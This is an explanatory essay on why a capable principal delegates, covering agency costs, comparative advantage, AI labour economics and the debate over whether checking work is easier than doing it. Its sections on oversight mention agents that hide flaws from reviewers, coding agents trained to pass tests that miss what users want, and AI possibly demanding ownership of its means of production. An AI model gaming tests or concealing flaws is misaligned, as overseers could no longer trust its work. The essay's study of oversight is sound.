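# Why a capable overseer delegates instead of doing the task itself

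## The question and the terms it needs

To delegate is to give someone else a task and some freedom to decide how to do it. A shopkeeper delegates by hiring a bookkeeper, a legislature by leaving interest rates to a central bank, and a programmer by asking an AI system to write a function. People often delegate because they lack the skill to do the task themselves. It is harder to see why someone who could do the task well would delegate it, since they then have to explain it and check the work, and they sometimes regret the choice.

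Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people want of them), met the question in an unusually clean form in an essay for an online wiki, Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. He imagines a human, Hugh, and an artificial agent, Arthur. Before each step Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate every available action if Hugh considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano expects such an agent to fail more gently than one that pursues a goal of its own. But the design has a ceiling. Arthur acts only in ways that look good to both of them, so the quality of its decisions cannot exceed the lesser of the two abilities:

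$$\text{quality} \le \min(\text{Arthur's ability},\ \text{Hugh's ability})$$

Christiano asks why Hugh would "be interested in this proposal, rather than doing things himself." If Hugh is more capable than Arthur, he would do better alone. Even if he is less capable, the result is no better than what he could manage himself. At chess, for instance, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which are not always good.

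His own answers, which a later section covers, are mostly about the cost of Hugh's attention and how much Hugh can do with it. The argument from the ceiling is only about quality, but a principal can gain or lose other things by handing over a task. Describing them requires a few terms, mostly from economics.

### Principal, agent, overseer

The principal is the person or group whose aim the work serves, and who chooses whether to do the task or delegate it. The agent, human or machine, carries out the delegated task. Christiano calls Hugh an overseer, and here the word means anyone who instructs, rates or checks the agent. The overseer is usually the principal, but it can be someone else, such as an auditor on whom shareholders rely.

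Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decision-making authority to the agent. The part about authority also applies to an AI system, though it signs no contract. Having this authority distinguishes an agent from a tool, which does one predefined thing when someone operates it. Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, place the delegate between the tool and the fully autonomous system because it makes and carries out decisions on request but has no lasting goals outside what someone has asked of it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, distinguish delegation from only dividing a job into pieces, because delegation also assigns responsibility and authority for each piece.

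Misalignment is a difference between what the agent pursues and what the principal wants. Tallinn and Ngo follow Christiano in distinguishing it from incompetence. An AI is aligned if it is trying to do what the human wants, even if it misunderstands what they want or fails at the task. Their aligned delegate tries to do only what its principal intends, within the scope of the task, so a delegate whose goals reach beyond that scope is misaligned. An assistant is aligned or misaligned only relative to a particular principal, since a developer, a user and a government may want different things from it.

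Agency cost is the economists' name for what such differences cost. Jensen and Meckling take their epigraph from Adam Smith, who did not expect company directors to watch over other people's money as anxiously as partners watch over their own, and they divide the cost into three parts:

- Monitoring: what the principal spends to keep the agent in line. They use the word broadly, so that it takes in budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as observation.
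- Bonding: what the agent spends to guarantee that it will not harm the principal, or that the principal will get compensation if it does.
- Residual loss: the harm that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from the ones that would serve the principal best, even after both sides have spent sensibly on monitoring and bonding.

Jensen and Meckling note in "Theory of the Firm" that agency costs arise in any cooperative effort, including the writing of their own paper. A principal who insists on an agent with no agency costs will therefore do everything alone. Whether to delegate depends on how large these costs are compared with what delegation saves.

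Checking cost is the time and effort it takes to find out whether delegated work is good enough. It overlaps with monitoring, but it remains even when the agent wants exactly what the principal wants, because that agent still makes mistakes and somebody has to look for them.

### When delegating pays

These pieces fit into one condition. A principal who could do the task does better to delegate it when

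$$V_a - w\,t_{\text{over}} - c - L \;>\; V_p - w\,t_{\text{do}}$$

$V_p$ is the value of the result when the principal produces it, and $V_a$ is its value when a faithful agent does. The task takes the principal $t_{\text{do}}$ hours to do, or $t_{\text{over}}$ hours to brief the agent and check its work. The opportunity cost of each hour is $w$, its value in the principal's best other use. The agent charges $c$. $L$ is the expected loss from misalignment, which includes only the harm from an agent that wants something other than what the principal wants. Honest mistakes lower $V_a$ instead. Agency cost is spread across three terms. Monitoring is part of $w\,t_{\text{over}}$, the agent tends to pass bonding costs on to the principal through $c$, and the residual loss is $L$.

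Rearranging shows the trade more plainly:

$$w\,(t_{\text{do}} - t_{\text{over}}) \;>\; (V_p - V_a) + c + L$$

The left side is the value of the hours the principal gets back, and the right side is what it gives up for them in quality, money and trust. Christiano's ceiling constrains only the first bracket on the right, implying that $V_p - V_a$ is never negative. Delegation can still be worthwhile in many cases, because the hours can be worth more than the total given up.

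A freelance translator does her own accounts and tax return. An hour of her time is worth €50 in translation work. The return takes her 10 hours and is worth €1,000 to her in refunds and avoided penalties. A bookkeeper would charge €200 and produce a return worth €950, because he does not know about one deductible trip. Briefing him and checking the result would take her 2 hours. He also works for a flat fee and would like to finish early, so he may leave some receipts unread, at an expected loss of €60 after her check. Delegating leaves her with 950 − 100 − 200 − 60 = €590, and doing the return herself leaves her with 1,000 − 500 = €500. She should therefore delegate, even though she is the better bookkeeper, unless her hour is worth less than €38.75.

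She also chooses how long to spend on oversight, and $L$ depends on how carefully she checks. Suppose the expected loss rises to €200 if she briefs him for half an hour and skips the check. Oversight and loss together then cost her €225. Four hours of oversight might bring the loss down to €20, but the total would be €220. At two hours the total is €160, so she is right to accept some expected loss rather than keep checking until she has caught everything.

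An expected loss is an average, however, so a rare outcome can raise it substantially if the damage is large enough. A one-in-ten-thousand chance that the agent does a million euros of damage adds €100 to $L$, which is more than the translator's €90 gain. She could use the bookkeeper for years without seeing any sign of that risk. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want tighter limits on the agent's authority for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or executing a financial trade.

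If failed work comes back to the principal, $t_{\text{over}}$ should also include the expected hours of redoing it. Figures from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from professional jobs, suggest how much this matters. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft, which the model GPT-5 generates in 4.5. If fixing a bad draft took no time, the expert would work 3.56 times faster with the model than without it. If the expert has to redo every failed draft from scratch, and 61% of them fail, the speed-up falls to 1.12 times. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and a better model would leave less to redo, but even with perfect and instant drafts, the 109 minutes of review would limit the speed-up to about 3.7 times. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a related but more detailed condition, with a separate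 term for redoing detected errors.

Small tasks are often not worth delegating, whatever the agent is like. Briefing the agent, agreeing terms and checking the work take some minimum time, and Tomašev and colleagues describe a complexity floor below which the overhead of delegation can exceed the value of the task. In the condition, $t_{\text{over}}$ then approaches $t_{\text{do}}$, leaving no time to save. *Gaining Control by Losing Control* presents a richer economic model with a similar result. The principal can either do preparatory work, such as raising capital, or leave it to the agent who will carry out the project, and doing it herself is best when it takes little effort.

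### Which term each reason moves

The many reasons people give for delegating can be sorted by which quantity in the condition they change. The table starts from the translator's €90 gain and changes one number at a time.

| Reason for delegating | Term | Change in the translator's case | Gain from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce time | $w$ | Her hour is worth €80 instead of €50 | €330 |
| Cheap checking | $t_{\text{over}}$ | Briefing and checking take 1 hour instead of 2 | €140 |
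| A cheap agent | $c$ | Software does the bookkeeper's work for €20 | €270 |
| A better-informed or abler agent | $V_a$ | An adviser knows of further reliefs worth €200 | €290 |
| An act the principal cannot credibly or permissibly perform | $V_p$ | A lender disregards accounts she drew up herself, so they are worth €600 to her | €490 |
| An end that depends on who does the task | none | | |

In practice, a change in one term usually comes with changes in others. The software may cost less but need more checking, and the adviser who knows of more reliefs also has more room to recommend the ones that earn a fee. Anyone who argues for delegation from a single row of the table should also explain what happens to the other terms.

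The condition covers every family of reasons except the one in the last row. $V_p$ and $V_a$ are used to compare two results, assuming that the principal cares about the result but not about who does the work. Sometimes who does the work is part of the aim. If a father asks his daughter to put up a shelf so that she learns how, he cannot achieve that by putting it up himself, however well he does it. A doctor who wants a second opinion also has to get it from someone else.

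Less admirable ends have the same structure. In *Self-interest Through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber ran laboratory experiments in which principals either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. The principals could have kept the money themselves, but on the researchers' account, delegation can distance them from direct responsibility for a selfish choice. One could fit such ends into the condition by raising $V_a$ until it gave the right answer, but the higher value would only reflect the principal's preference for someone else to act, without explaining it.

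### Stronger, equal and weaker principals

How the terms balance depends heavily on whether the overseer or the delegate is better at the task. Capability here means skill at the particular task. For example, a hospital director may be a better surgeon than her accountant but worse at judging a balance sheet.

When the principal is more capable than the agent, $V_a$ is below $V_p$ and delegation produces a worse result. The translator is in this position. Delegating benefits her only if the hours she gets back are worth more than the lost quality, the fee and the risk combined. Economists use comparative advantage, the subject of the next section, to explain why this is so often the case.

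When the principal and the agent are equally capable, quality drops out and the condition becomes $w\,(t_{\text{do}} - t_{\text{over}}) > c + L$. Equal skill alone does not make delegation worthwhile. Suppose the agent also needs the same number of hours and charges what the principal's own hour is worth, so that $c = w\,t_{\text{do}}$. The condition is then $-w\,t_{\text{over}} > L$, which can never hold because neither oversight time nor expected loss can be negative. Two parties alike in skill, speed and the price of their time therefore have reason to delegate to each other only if they differ in some other way or if delegating serves a purpose that the condition leaves out.

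A principal who is less capable than the agent could benefit from delegating even if it saved no time, because $V_a$ is now above $V_p$. Christiano's ceiling limits this benefit. If the principal accepts only work that it would itself have rated highly, much of the agent's extra ability is wasted. In Christiano's extreme case, an Arthur so much cleverer than Hugh that it knows exactly what Hugh will say ends up simply doing what Hugh instructs.

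The ceiling can be higher than what Hugh can do himself, because "ability" in the formula has to mean his ability to judge an action, and people can often judge what they cannot do. Tallinn and Ngo give the example of a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from human evaluations, although people could not demonstrate the movement well. Extra thinking time can also make up for lower ability. In Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, Christiano proposes that a weaker overseer who thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself, and that this agent can then oversee one slightly smarter still. If the overseer actually does that thinking, the time counts toward $t_{\text{over}}$.

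Where such methods don't work, the principal can only defer, which means acting on the agent's judgement without being able to check it. The principal then has trouble with $L$ as well as $V_a$. For example, a patient who knows nothing about surgery cannot tell from the advice alone whether the surgeon recommends an operation because it will help or because it pays.

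## Scarce time and the better worker

A translator hands her accounts to a bookkeeper who is worse at them than she is, because her time is worth more spent translating. Economists call this pattern comparative advantage. It depends on what each party gives up by doing a task, not on who does the task better.

Suppose a principal can produce either 10 designs or 20 drafts in a day, while an agent can produce either 1 design or 10 drafts. The principal needs 10 drafts a day and wants as many designs as possible.

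| | Designs in a day | Drafts in a day | Designs given up per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Agent | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

Working alone, the principal spends half the day on drafts and finishes 5 designs. If the agent writes the drafts, she finishes 10. He gives up 1 design to write them and she gains 5, so both are better off if she gives him between 1 and 5 designs in return. A more skilled agent could be less useful to her. If he could make 5 designs a day instead of 1, he would give up 5 to write the drafts, and would want as many in return as she gains.

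The example leaves out the time she spends briefing the agent and checking his work. For each tenth of a day this takes, she makes one fewer design. If it takes half the day, she is back to 5 designs and has gained nothing, even if the agent works for free. If she has to pay him the 1 design he could have made on his own, the gain is gone once briefing and checking take 40% of the day.

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, uses a textbook example that goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, in which a venture capitalist hires a secretary even though he types faster than the secretary does. Smith points out that the example depends on there being only one of the venture capitalist. If he could get a copy of himself for less than the secretary's wage, he would have the copy do the typing.

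### Passing up the exceptions

The principal in the example knows in advance which tasks to hand over, but in a lot of work nobody knows how hard a problem is until someone has tried to solve it. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) shows how an organisation can still save its experts' time. Workers learn to solve the common problems, try every problem first, and pass only the exceptions to a specialist. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said in 1924 that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions."

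Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, quote Sloan and use a simple version of the model. Each worker meets one problem per period and can solve a share $z$ of them. A question takes the expert a fraction $h$ of a period, whether or not she knows the answer. A team of $n$ workers asks $n(1-z)$ questions per period, which fill the expert's time when

$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

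With $h = 0.2$ and $z = 0.9$, each worker needs the expert for 0.02 of a period on average, so she can serve 50 of them. If the workers could solve only half of their problems, she could serve 10.

On their own, the 50 workers would solve 45 problems per period. With help from an expert who can solve 98% of all problems, they would solve 49. She therefore adds 4 solved problems, compared with the 0.98 she would solve working alone. This advantage depends on questions being quick to answer. If each took 0.8 of a period, she could help only 12.5 workers and would add 1 solved problem, about as many as she would solve alone.

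The model also assumes that workers know exactly when they are stuck, so the expert never has to check an answer that a worker believes is right. If she did check those answers, at 0.05 of a period each, a worker would take up 0.065 of her time instead of 0.02, and she could serve about 15 workers instead of 50.

In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard fit a model of knowledge hierarchies to data on American lawyers' earnings and how they organise their work. They estimate that working hierarchically raises the industry's output by at least 30%. The estimate depends on the model being right, since nobody observed the same lawyers working without a hierarchy.

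### AI as worker and as expert

Ide and Talamàs then add AI to the hierarchy. Firms can rent computing power, or compute, and turn it into AI agents that all have the same knowledge, $z_{AI}$. An autonomous AI can work on problems and answer questions, while a non-autonomous one can only answer questions. Compute is plentiful compared with human time, so some autonomous agents always work alone. This sets the rent of an autonomous agent at $z_{AI}$, the output it would produce alone, and any firm that wants one as a worker or an expert has to pay that much.

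The AI's effect on people depends on where its knowledge falls in the old hierarchy. If it knows about as much as the previous workers did, the best experts move to overseeing AI workers, and the least knowledgeable people have to take their questions to weaker experts, some of them former workers who have moved up. If it knows as much as the previous experts did, it becomes a cheap expert for the least knowledgeable people, and the weakest human experts move down into routine work.

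The table gives pay in solved problems per period, using Ide and Talamàs's equations with $h = 0.5$ and people's knowledge spread evenly from 0 (can solve nothing) to 1 (can solve everything).

| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous AI at worker level ($z_{AI} = 0.425$) | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Autonomous AI at expert level ($z_{AI} = 0.85$) | 0.43 | 2.00 |
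| AI at expert level that can only advise ($z_{AI} = 0.85$) | 0.85 | 1.24 |

The bottom two rows show the effect of opportunity cost. An AI that can only advise has no other use, so its rent is zero, and someone who could solve nothing alone keeps the whole 0.85 that its advice makes possible. An autonomous AI with the same knowledge could produce 0.85 on its own. It can advise two such people, so each has to give up half of that. The most knowledgeable person prefers the autonomous AI because it supplies her with cheap workers. Total output is also higher when the AI is autonomous. But a person with exactly the same knowledge as the autonomous AI loses, whatever that level of knowledge is.

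Ide and Talamàs think their model reconciles two sets of findings. Studies of AI assistants often found that the least skilled gained most, which fits an AI that advises. But one study of job advertisements found fewer openings for entry-level office work after ChatGPT appeared and more for executives, which fits a worker-level AI that acts. Both sets of findings come from early systems, and none of the studies tested the model.

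The model ranks everyone on a single scale of knowledge, so whoever knows more can solve every problem that those who know less can solve. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and gives each problem two dimensions. A person and an AI can be strong in different dimensions and together solve problems that neither could solve alone, which gives even a very capable AI a reason to work with people.

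On the single scale, people's prospects get worse at the extremes. If the AI can solve every problem, even the most knowledgeable people lose. If compute outgrows the supply of problems worth working on, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

### A principal that can be copied

If the principal is itself an AI, far better than any person at everything, the arithmetic of designs and drafts still works, but the AI's time may not be scarce. Unlike a human principal, who cannot buy a second day to work in, an AI can run another copy of itself if there are chips to run it on. It therefore gains by hiring a person only if its own running time is scarce and another copy would cost more than the person. In the example, a copy could write the 10 drafts in half a day, so the AI would never pay the agent more for them than half a day of chips costs.

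Copies of the best systems are still fairly scarce. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. For comparison, Ide and Talamàs cite official figures that more than 100 million Americans do knowledge work. But Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If that continues, a task that costs $130 to run today will cost about $10 next year, and a person who competes for it will have to match the new price.

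Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even so. A 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives the full argument, using a toy example with a fixed amount of compute. In an hour, an AI doctor using that compute produces $1,000 of value and a human doctor produces $200. The same compute could instead produce $2,000 of engineering. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less, so the human doctor sees the patient, although she produces a fifth as much value as the AI doctor.

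The usual objection is that compute will become extremely cheap. Smith replies that this confuses the cost of making compute with its opportunity cost. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more of everything AI can do, which raises the value of AI's best uses. He adds that a society this rich would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. Compute will always be finite, so some tasks will always be a poor use of it.

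Whether the human doctor earns a good living, however, depends on what the compute could earn elsewhere. Suppose compute is now so plentiful that the next hour of AI engineering is worth only $900. The patient can rent the AI doctor for $900 and get $1,000 of value, a surplus of $100. The human doctor's appointment is worth $200, so she can charge at most $100 if the patient is to be as well off. If the next hour of engineering is worth $800, she has to work for nothing, even though her comparative advantage in medicine hasn't changed. Smith's argument therefore requires demand for AI's best uses to keep pace with the supply of compute, which is possible but does not follow from comparative advantage.

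Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the general point that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, however low. By AGI, artificial general intelligence, he means technology that can substitute for human workers in every task. He starts from a standard production function in which output depends on technology $A$, labour $L$, capital $K$ and land $W$. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds:

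$$Y = A L^a K^b W^c, \qquad \text{wage} = a A L^{a-1} K^b W^c, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

AGI adds to $L$. With $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.3$ and $c = 0.1$, for instance, ten times as much labour cuts the wage by 60% if nothing else changes. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage still falls by 21%, because the amount of land has not grown. Better technology could offset the fall, and Barnett expects it may do so for many years, but not forever, because technology has physical limits and AGIs can keep multiplying until land or energy runs short.

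In a world without AI, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and labour becomes scarce again. AGIs would replace that floor with their own running costs, which might be lower than a person's. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

Comparative advantage also assumes that both parties keep what they own. In the example, the agent's drafts are worth at most 5 designs a day to the principal. If the land and energy that support the agent could instead run another copy of the principal, they would be worth 10. The principal gains from trading with the agent but would gain more from having the agent's resources. Smith himself cites horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things but still disappeared from cities once people had more profitable uses for the land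 their stables occupied.

Unlike horses, people can own land or shares in the companies that run the AI, and those who do would receive the higher rents themselves. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue on this basis in *Life after work* that most people could live much better even as their wages collapse. They write on the blog of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. However, many people own little that would pay them such an income. Smith now stresses that he only ever said plentiful jobs were possible, and he favours legal limits on the energy and land that data centres can take. He also worries that AI might one day demand ownership of its own means of production, in which case the profits would no longer go to people.

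### Pay when compute can do everything

Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare people in a world with AGI to ants. An AGI has opportunity costs too, so it might find some exchange with the ants worthwhile. They suggest reading Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) as a formal version of this idea.

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, defines AGI as knowing how to turn compute into any kind of work that people now do. Replacing one unit of a person's work of type $\omega$ takes $\alpha(\omega)$ units of compute, so a person who does that work frees $\alpha(\omega)$ units for something else. If a unit of compute adds $A$ to output, the person's pay is

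$$\text{wage} = A\,\alpha(\omega)$$

A plumber whose hour of work would take 50 units of compute to replace, at $2 a unit, earns $100 an hour. Wages are highest for the skills that take the most compute to replace. Restrepo also shows that $A$ settles at a constant as compute grows, so the plumber's pay stops rising even if the economy doubles many times.

AI cannot specialise in designs indefinitely, as the principal did, and leave the drafts to people. Restrepo explains that what he calls bottleneck work, such as energy production or logistics, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. If AI made only designs, their number would keep growing, but the number of drafts would be limited to what people could write. So AI eventually produces drafts as well. A draft then sells for half a design, which is what the AI gives up to make one. At that price the agent earns 5 designs for a day's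 work, the top of the original bargaining range, but he can never earn more. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, such as hospitality or live performance, without which the economy could still grow. Pay for that work stays below the cost of automating it, since otherwise it would be worth automating.

As compute grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second for a human brain and a possible $10^{54}$ for all computers in the very long run. Even at the higher estimate for the brain, ten billion people would supply about one part in $10^{26}$ of total computing power. These figures assume that an AI needs as much computing as a brain to do the same job. If it needs less, both $\alpha$ and the wage are smaller.

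Restrepo also proves that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If they fell below that level, a group of workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce as they used to, and earn their old wages. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land is also scarce, the zone has to compete with data centres for it, and wages can fall as Barnett describes. Restrepo thinks the fall would be limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. The two models therefore differ mainly in how scarce these other inputs will be.

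A floor under total wages does not protect each worker. People earn a premium while only they can do some essential task, but they lose it when AI learns the last task that requires their skill. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages collapse if there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do and automation reaches it. Wages may rise forever if there is no such limit and automation is slow enough.

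Restrepo's workers need no instructions and nobody checks what they do. Suppose that briefing a person and checking a unit of their work takes an AI $\beta$ units of compute. The most it would pay for the work is then

$$A\,(\alpha - \beta)$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, no positive wage is low enough to make delegation worthwhile, and the loss from delegating grows as compute becomes scarcer. Smith's opportunity-cost argument does not justify delegating here, because briefing and checking draw on the same scarce compute as the task.

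Greater ability makes this more likely. If the principal in the first example became ten times faster at both tasks, its comparative advantage would not change, but it could write the 10 drafts in a twentieth of a day instead of half a day. Delegating them would then save time only if briefing and checking the agent took less than a twentieth of a day. A faster AI would also brief and check faster, but the people it delegates to would still answer questions and correct mistakes at human speed, and they would make errors as often as before. An AI with scarce compute would therefore have most reason to give people work that takes it a lot of compute to do and very little to check.

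## Checking work instead of doing it

Some work takes a long time to do and very little time to check. A person can find two numbers that multiply to 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and will succeed at the 23rd, which is 83. Someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can confirm the factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible.

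Some tasks are easier to check than to do because the solver has to search through many candidates, while the checker tests only one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudokus and crosswords as everyday examples. A principal who is excellent at sudoku still saves time by delegating the puzzles. She also has little to fear from misalignment, because she would catch any wrong answer and a dishonest agent could only waste her time.

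Wei also mentions websites like Instagram, which take a team of engineers years to write, though seeing whether the site works takes little time. That quick check covers only what a visitor can see. Confirming that no sequence of requests lets a stranger read private messages is much harder, because the checker has to rule out every sequence.

Even a small program can have too many cases to test. If it takes two 32-bit numbers as input, there are about 18 billion billion possible pairs, and testing a billion per second would take 585 years. If the program fails on only one pair, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it. Reading the code may reveal more, but the reader has to understand every part of it, which can take as long as writing it.

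Strategic advice is hard to check for a different reason. Suppose a consultant advises a firm to enter a new market. The directors may not learn for years whether the advice was good, and even then they will not see what would have happened if they had stayed out. To judge the advice beforehand, they would have to repeat much of the analysis. A director who could do that analysis well saves little by delegating it, unless she trusts the consultant.

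### Is checking easier in general?

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that in many domains, evaluating work is easier than producing it. His essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* proposes that AI systems produce most alignment research while people focus on evaluating it. That would speed up research even if the systems were somewhat worse at it than people.

Leike draws part of his evidence from computer science. P is roughly the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Leike also points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that buyers can compare phones they could never build. Employers spend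 far less time appraising an employee than the employee spends working, and Leike thinks they would not bother if they learned nothing from appraisals.

His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees deciding at random would agree 62.5% of the time. At 77% agreement, each would still reject 46% of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees can also agree because both missed the same error. Reviews therefore provide some information about a paper's quality for about a hundredth of the effort of writing it, but an author who wanted to get a flawed paper accepted would have a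 fair chance.

Leike himself lists exceptions to the claim that checking work is easier than doing it. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need a laboratory to check what is in them, and the market is full of poor products. A flaw is also harder to find if someone has hidden it. Leike thinks that if a reviewer can't run code because it may be dangerous, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he made the more limited claim that evaluation is easier "for a lot of tasks that we care about."

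John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that the argument from NP assumes what it is meant to show. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't be used to show how common such problems are. As a counterexample, he notes that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no general method can determine whether any given program will stop. Checking is harder here because the method has to work on every possible program, while the writer can choose an easy one.

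Paul Christiano replies that the checker can send back anything that is not clearly right. Most websites do a version of this. It is hard to tell whether a piece of web code is harmless, so they don't let users post it and instead offer a restricted format in which harmful content is easier to rule out. This approach leads to the ceiling Christiano himself describes, because the principal also turns away good work whose quality she cannot see.

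Wentworth also doubts the everyday evidence. He argues that reviewing a paper seems easy because nobody expects reviewers to find every error. If they faced a death sentence for missing one, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answers that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either. Wentworth adds that people mostly outsource work that is easy to check, so their experience of outsourcing is a biased sample. Code can be hard to check, and therefore hard to outsource. A contractor can prove mathematically that a program meets a specification, but writing a specification that captures everything the client wants may take as much work as writing the program.

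Christiano argues that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. That may not be enough when one missed fault could do enormous damage, as with the translator's rare million-euro loss. But even a modest chance of detection can deter cheating, though only by an agent that cares about the penalty. If such an agent would gain €1,000 by cheating and lose €20,000 if the principal found out, a chance of detection above 5% makes cheating unprofitable.

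Christiano also notes that a flaw is usually quick to confirm once someone has pointed it out, even if it took a long time to find. A principal could therefore employ a second agent to look for flaws in the first one's work. However, confirming the flaws it reports does not show that there are no others.

Leike's examples show that a principal can judge a great deal of work with much less effort than doing it would take. Wentworth's objections show that she cannot assume this of any particular task, especially when the agent may be hiding something. Neither shows whether the most important tasks are usually much easier to check than to do. Christiano suggests studying fields where the truth eventually comes out, such as software security, and measuring how many hours reviewers need to notice a flaw or to recognise one that somebody shows them. The results will probably differ between fields,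 and they can change as agents improve. *The Verification Horizon* argues that for coding agents, checking the work has already become harder than doing it. Any automatic test only approximates what the user wants, and training an agent to pass the test widens the gap between the two.

### How much checking a worker will choose

So far the principal has done her own checking, but in most organisations an employee does it. The employee puts in the effort of checking, while the employer bears most of the damage from a missed error. Huang and colleagues model a worker in this position who can do a task herself or delegate it to an AI system.

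The worker delegates a share $d$ of her tasks and puts effort $s$, between 0 and 1, into checking the results. She gets a task right with probability $p_w$, and the AI with probability $p_a$. The detection function $\varphi(s)$ gives the chance that she notices an error the AI has made. If she notices one, she redoes the task herself. The overall probability of success is

$$p = (1-d)\,p_w + d\,p_a + d\,(1-p_a)\,\varphi(s)\,p_w$$

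The three terms cover tasks she does correctly herself, tasks the AI gets right, and AI errors that she catches and puts right. Her total cost has a similar form:

$$\text{cost} = (1-d)\,C_w + d\,\big[\,C_a + C_v(s) + (1-p_a)\,\varphi(s)\,C_w\,\big]$$

Here $C_w$ is her cost of doing the task, $C_a$ is the cost of running the AI, and $C_v(s)$ is the cost of checking. She incurs $C_w$ again whenever she redoes a task.

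Without effort she detects nothing, and each further bit of effort helps less than the one before. In their main example, Huang and colleagues use

$$\varphi(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + 2\alpha s}$$

where $\alpha$ is her skill at checking. At full effort, a worker with a skill of 0.2 notices 29% of the AI's errors, and one with a skill of 2 notices 80%.

The worker gains $b_W$ if the task succeeds and loses $\ell_W$ if it fails, so her utility is $b_W\,p - \ell_W(1-p) - \text{cost}$. The institution's utility has the same form, but the institution has more at stake and counts only a fraction $\xi$ of her costs, set to 0.3. By default, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The AI costs nothing to run, and checking with effort $s$ costs $s$. Success is worth +8 to the worker and +14 to the institution, and failure is worth −6 and −12. Huang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration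 and did not estimate them from data.

Suppose it costs the worker 4 to do the task herself. The table compares the result of her best choice with the result of having no AI, at several levels of checking skill. The figures are calculated from Huang and colleagues' formulas, and the charts in their paper stop at a skill of 1.

| | Checking effort | Success | Worker's utility | Institution's utility |
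|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, does the task herself | – | 75% | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Delegates, skill 0.2 | 0 | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates, skill 1 | 0.57 | 79% | 3.7 | 8.1 |
| Delegates, skill 2 | 0.50 | 83% | 4.1 | 9.0 |

Every worker in the table is better off with AI, but the institution loses when the worker is a poor checker. A worker with a skill of 0.2 checks nothing because checking isn't worth the effort to her, not because she is lazy or overconfident. Catching an error gives her a 75% chance of turning a loss of 6 into a gain of 8, which is worth 10.5, or 6.5 after subtracting the cost of 4 for redoing the task. The AI makes an error 35% of the time, so at her skill level the first bit of effort returns only 0.91 for every 1 it costs.

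The same effort would gain the institution about 2.6, minus only 0.3 for the effort itself. If the worker checked with full effort, the institution's utility would be about 6.4, slightly higher than without AI, but hers would fall from 3.1 to 2.75. Most of the institution's loss therefore comes from a conflict of interest with the worker, not with the AI, which in this model makes mistakes but has no aims of its own.

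If the institution can observe how much she checks, it can pay her to check more. Huang and colleagues examine a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, which would make a little checking worthwhile for her. The institution's utility, net of the reward, would rise to about 5.2, which is still less than it had without AI.

### Why small differences cause jumps

In the example above, the worker begins to check once her skill passes about 0.22, and the amount of checking rises smoothly from zero as her skill increases. The institution is better off than it was without AI only once her skill passes about 0.38, so a worker with a skill of 0.3 checks her work but still leaves the institution worse off.

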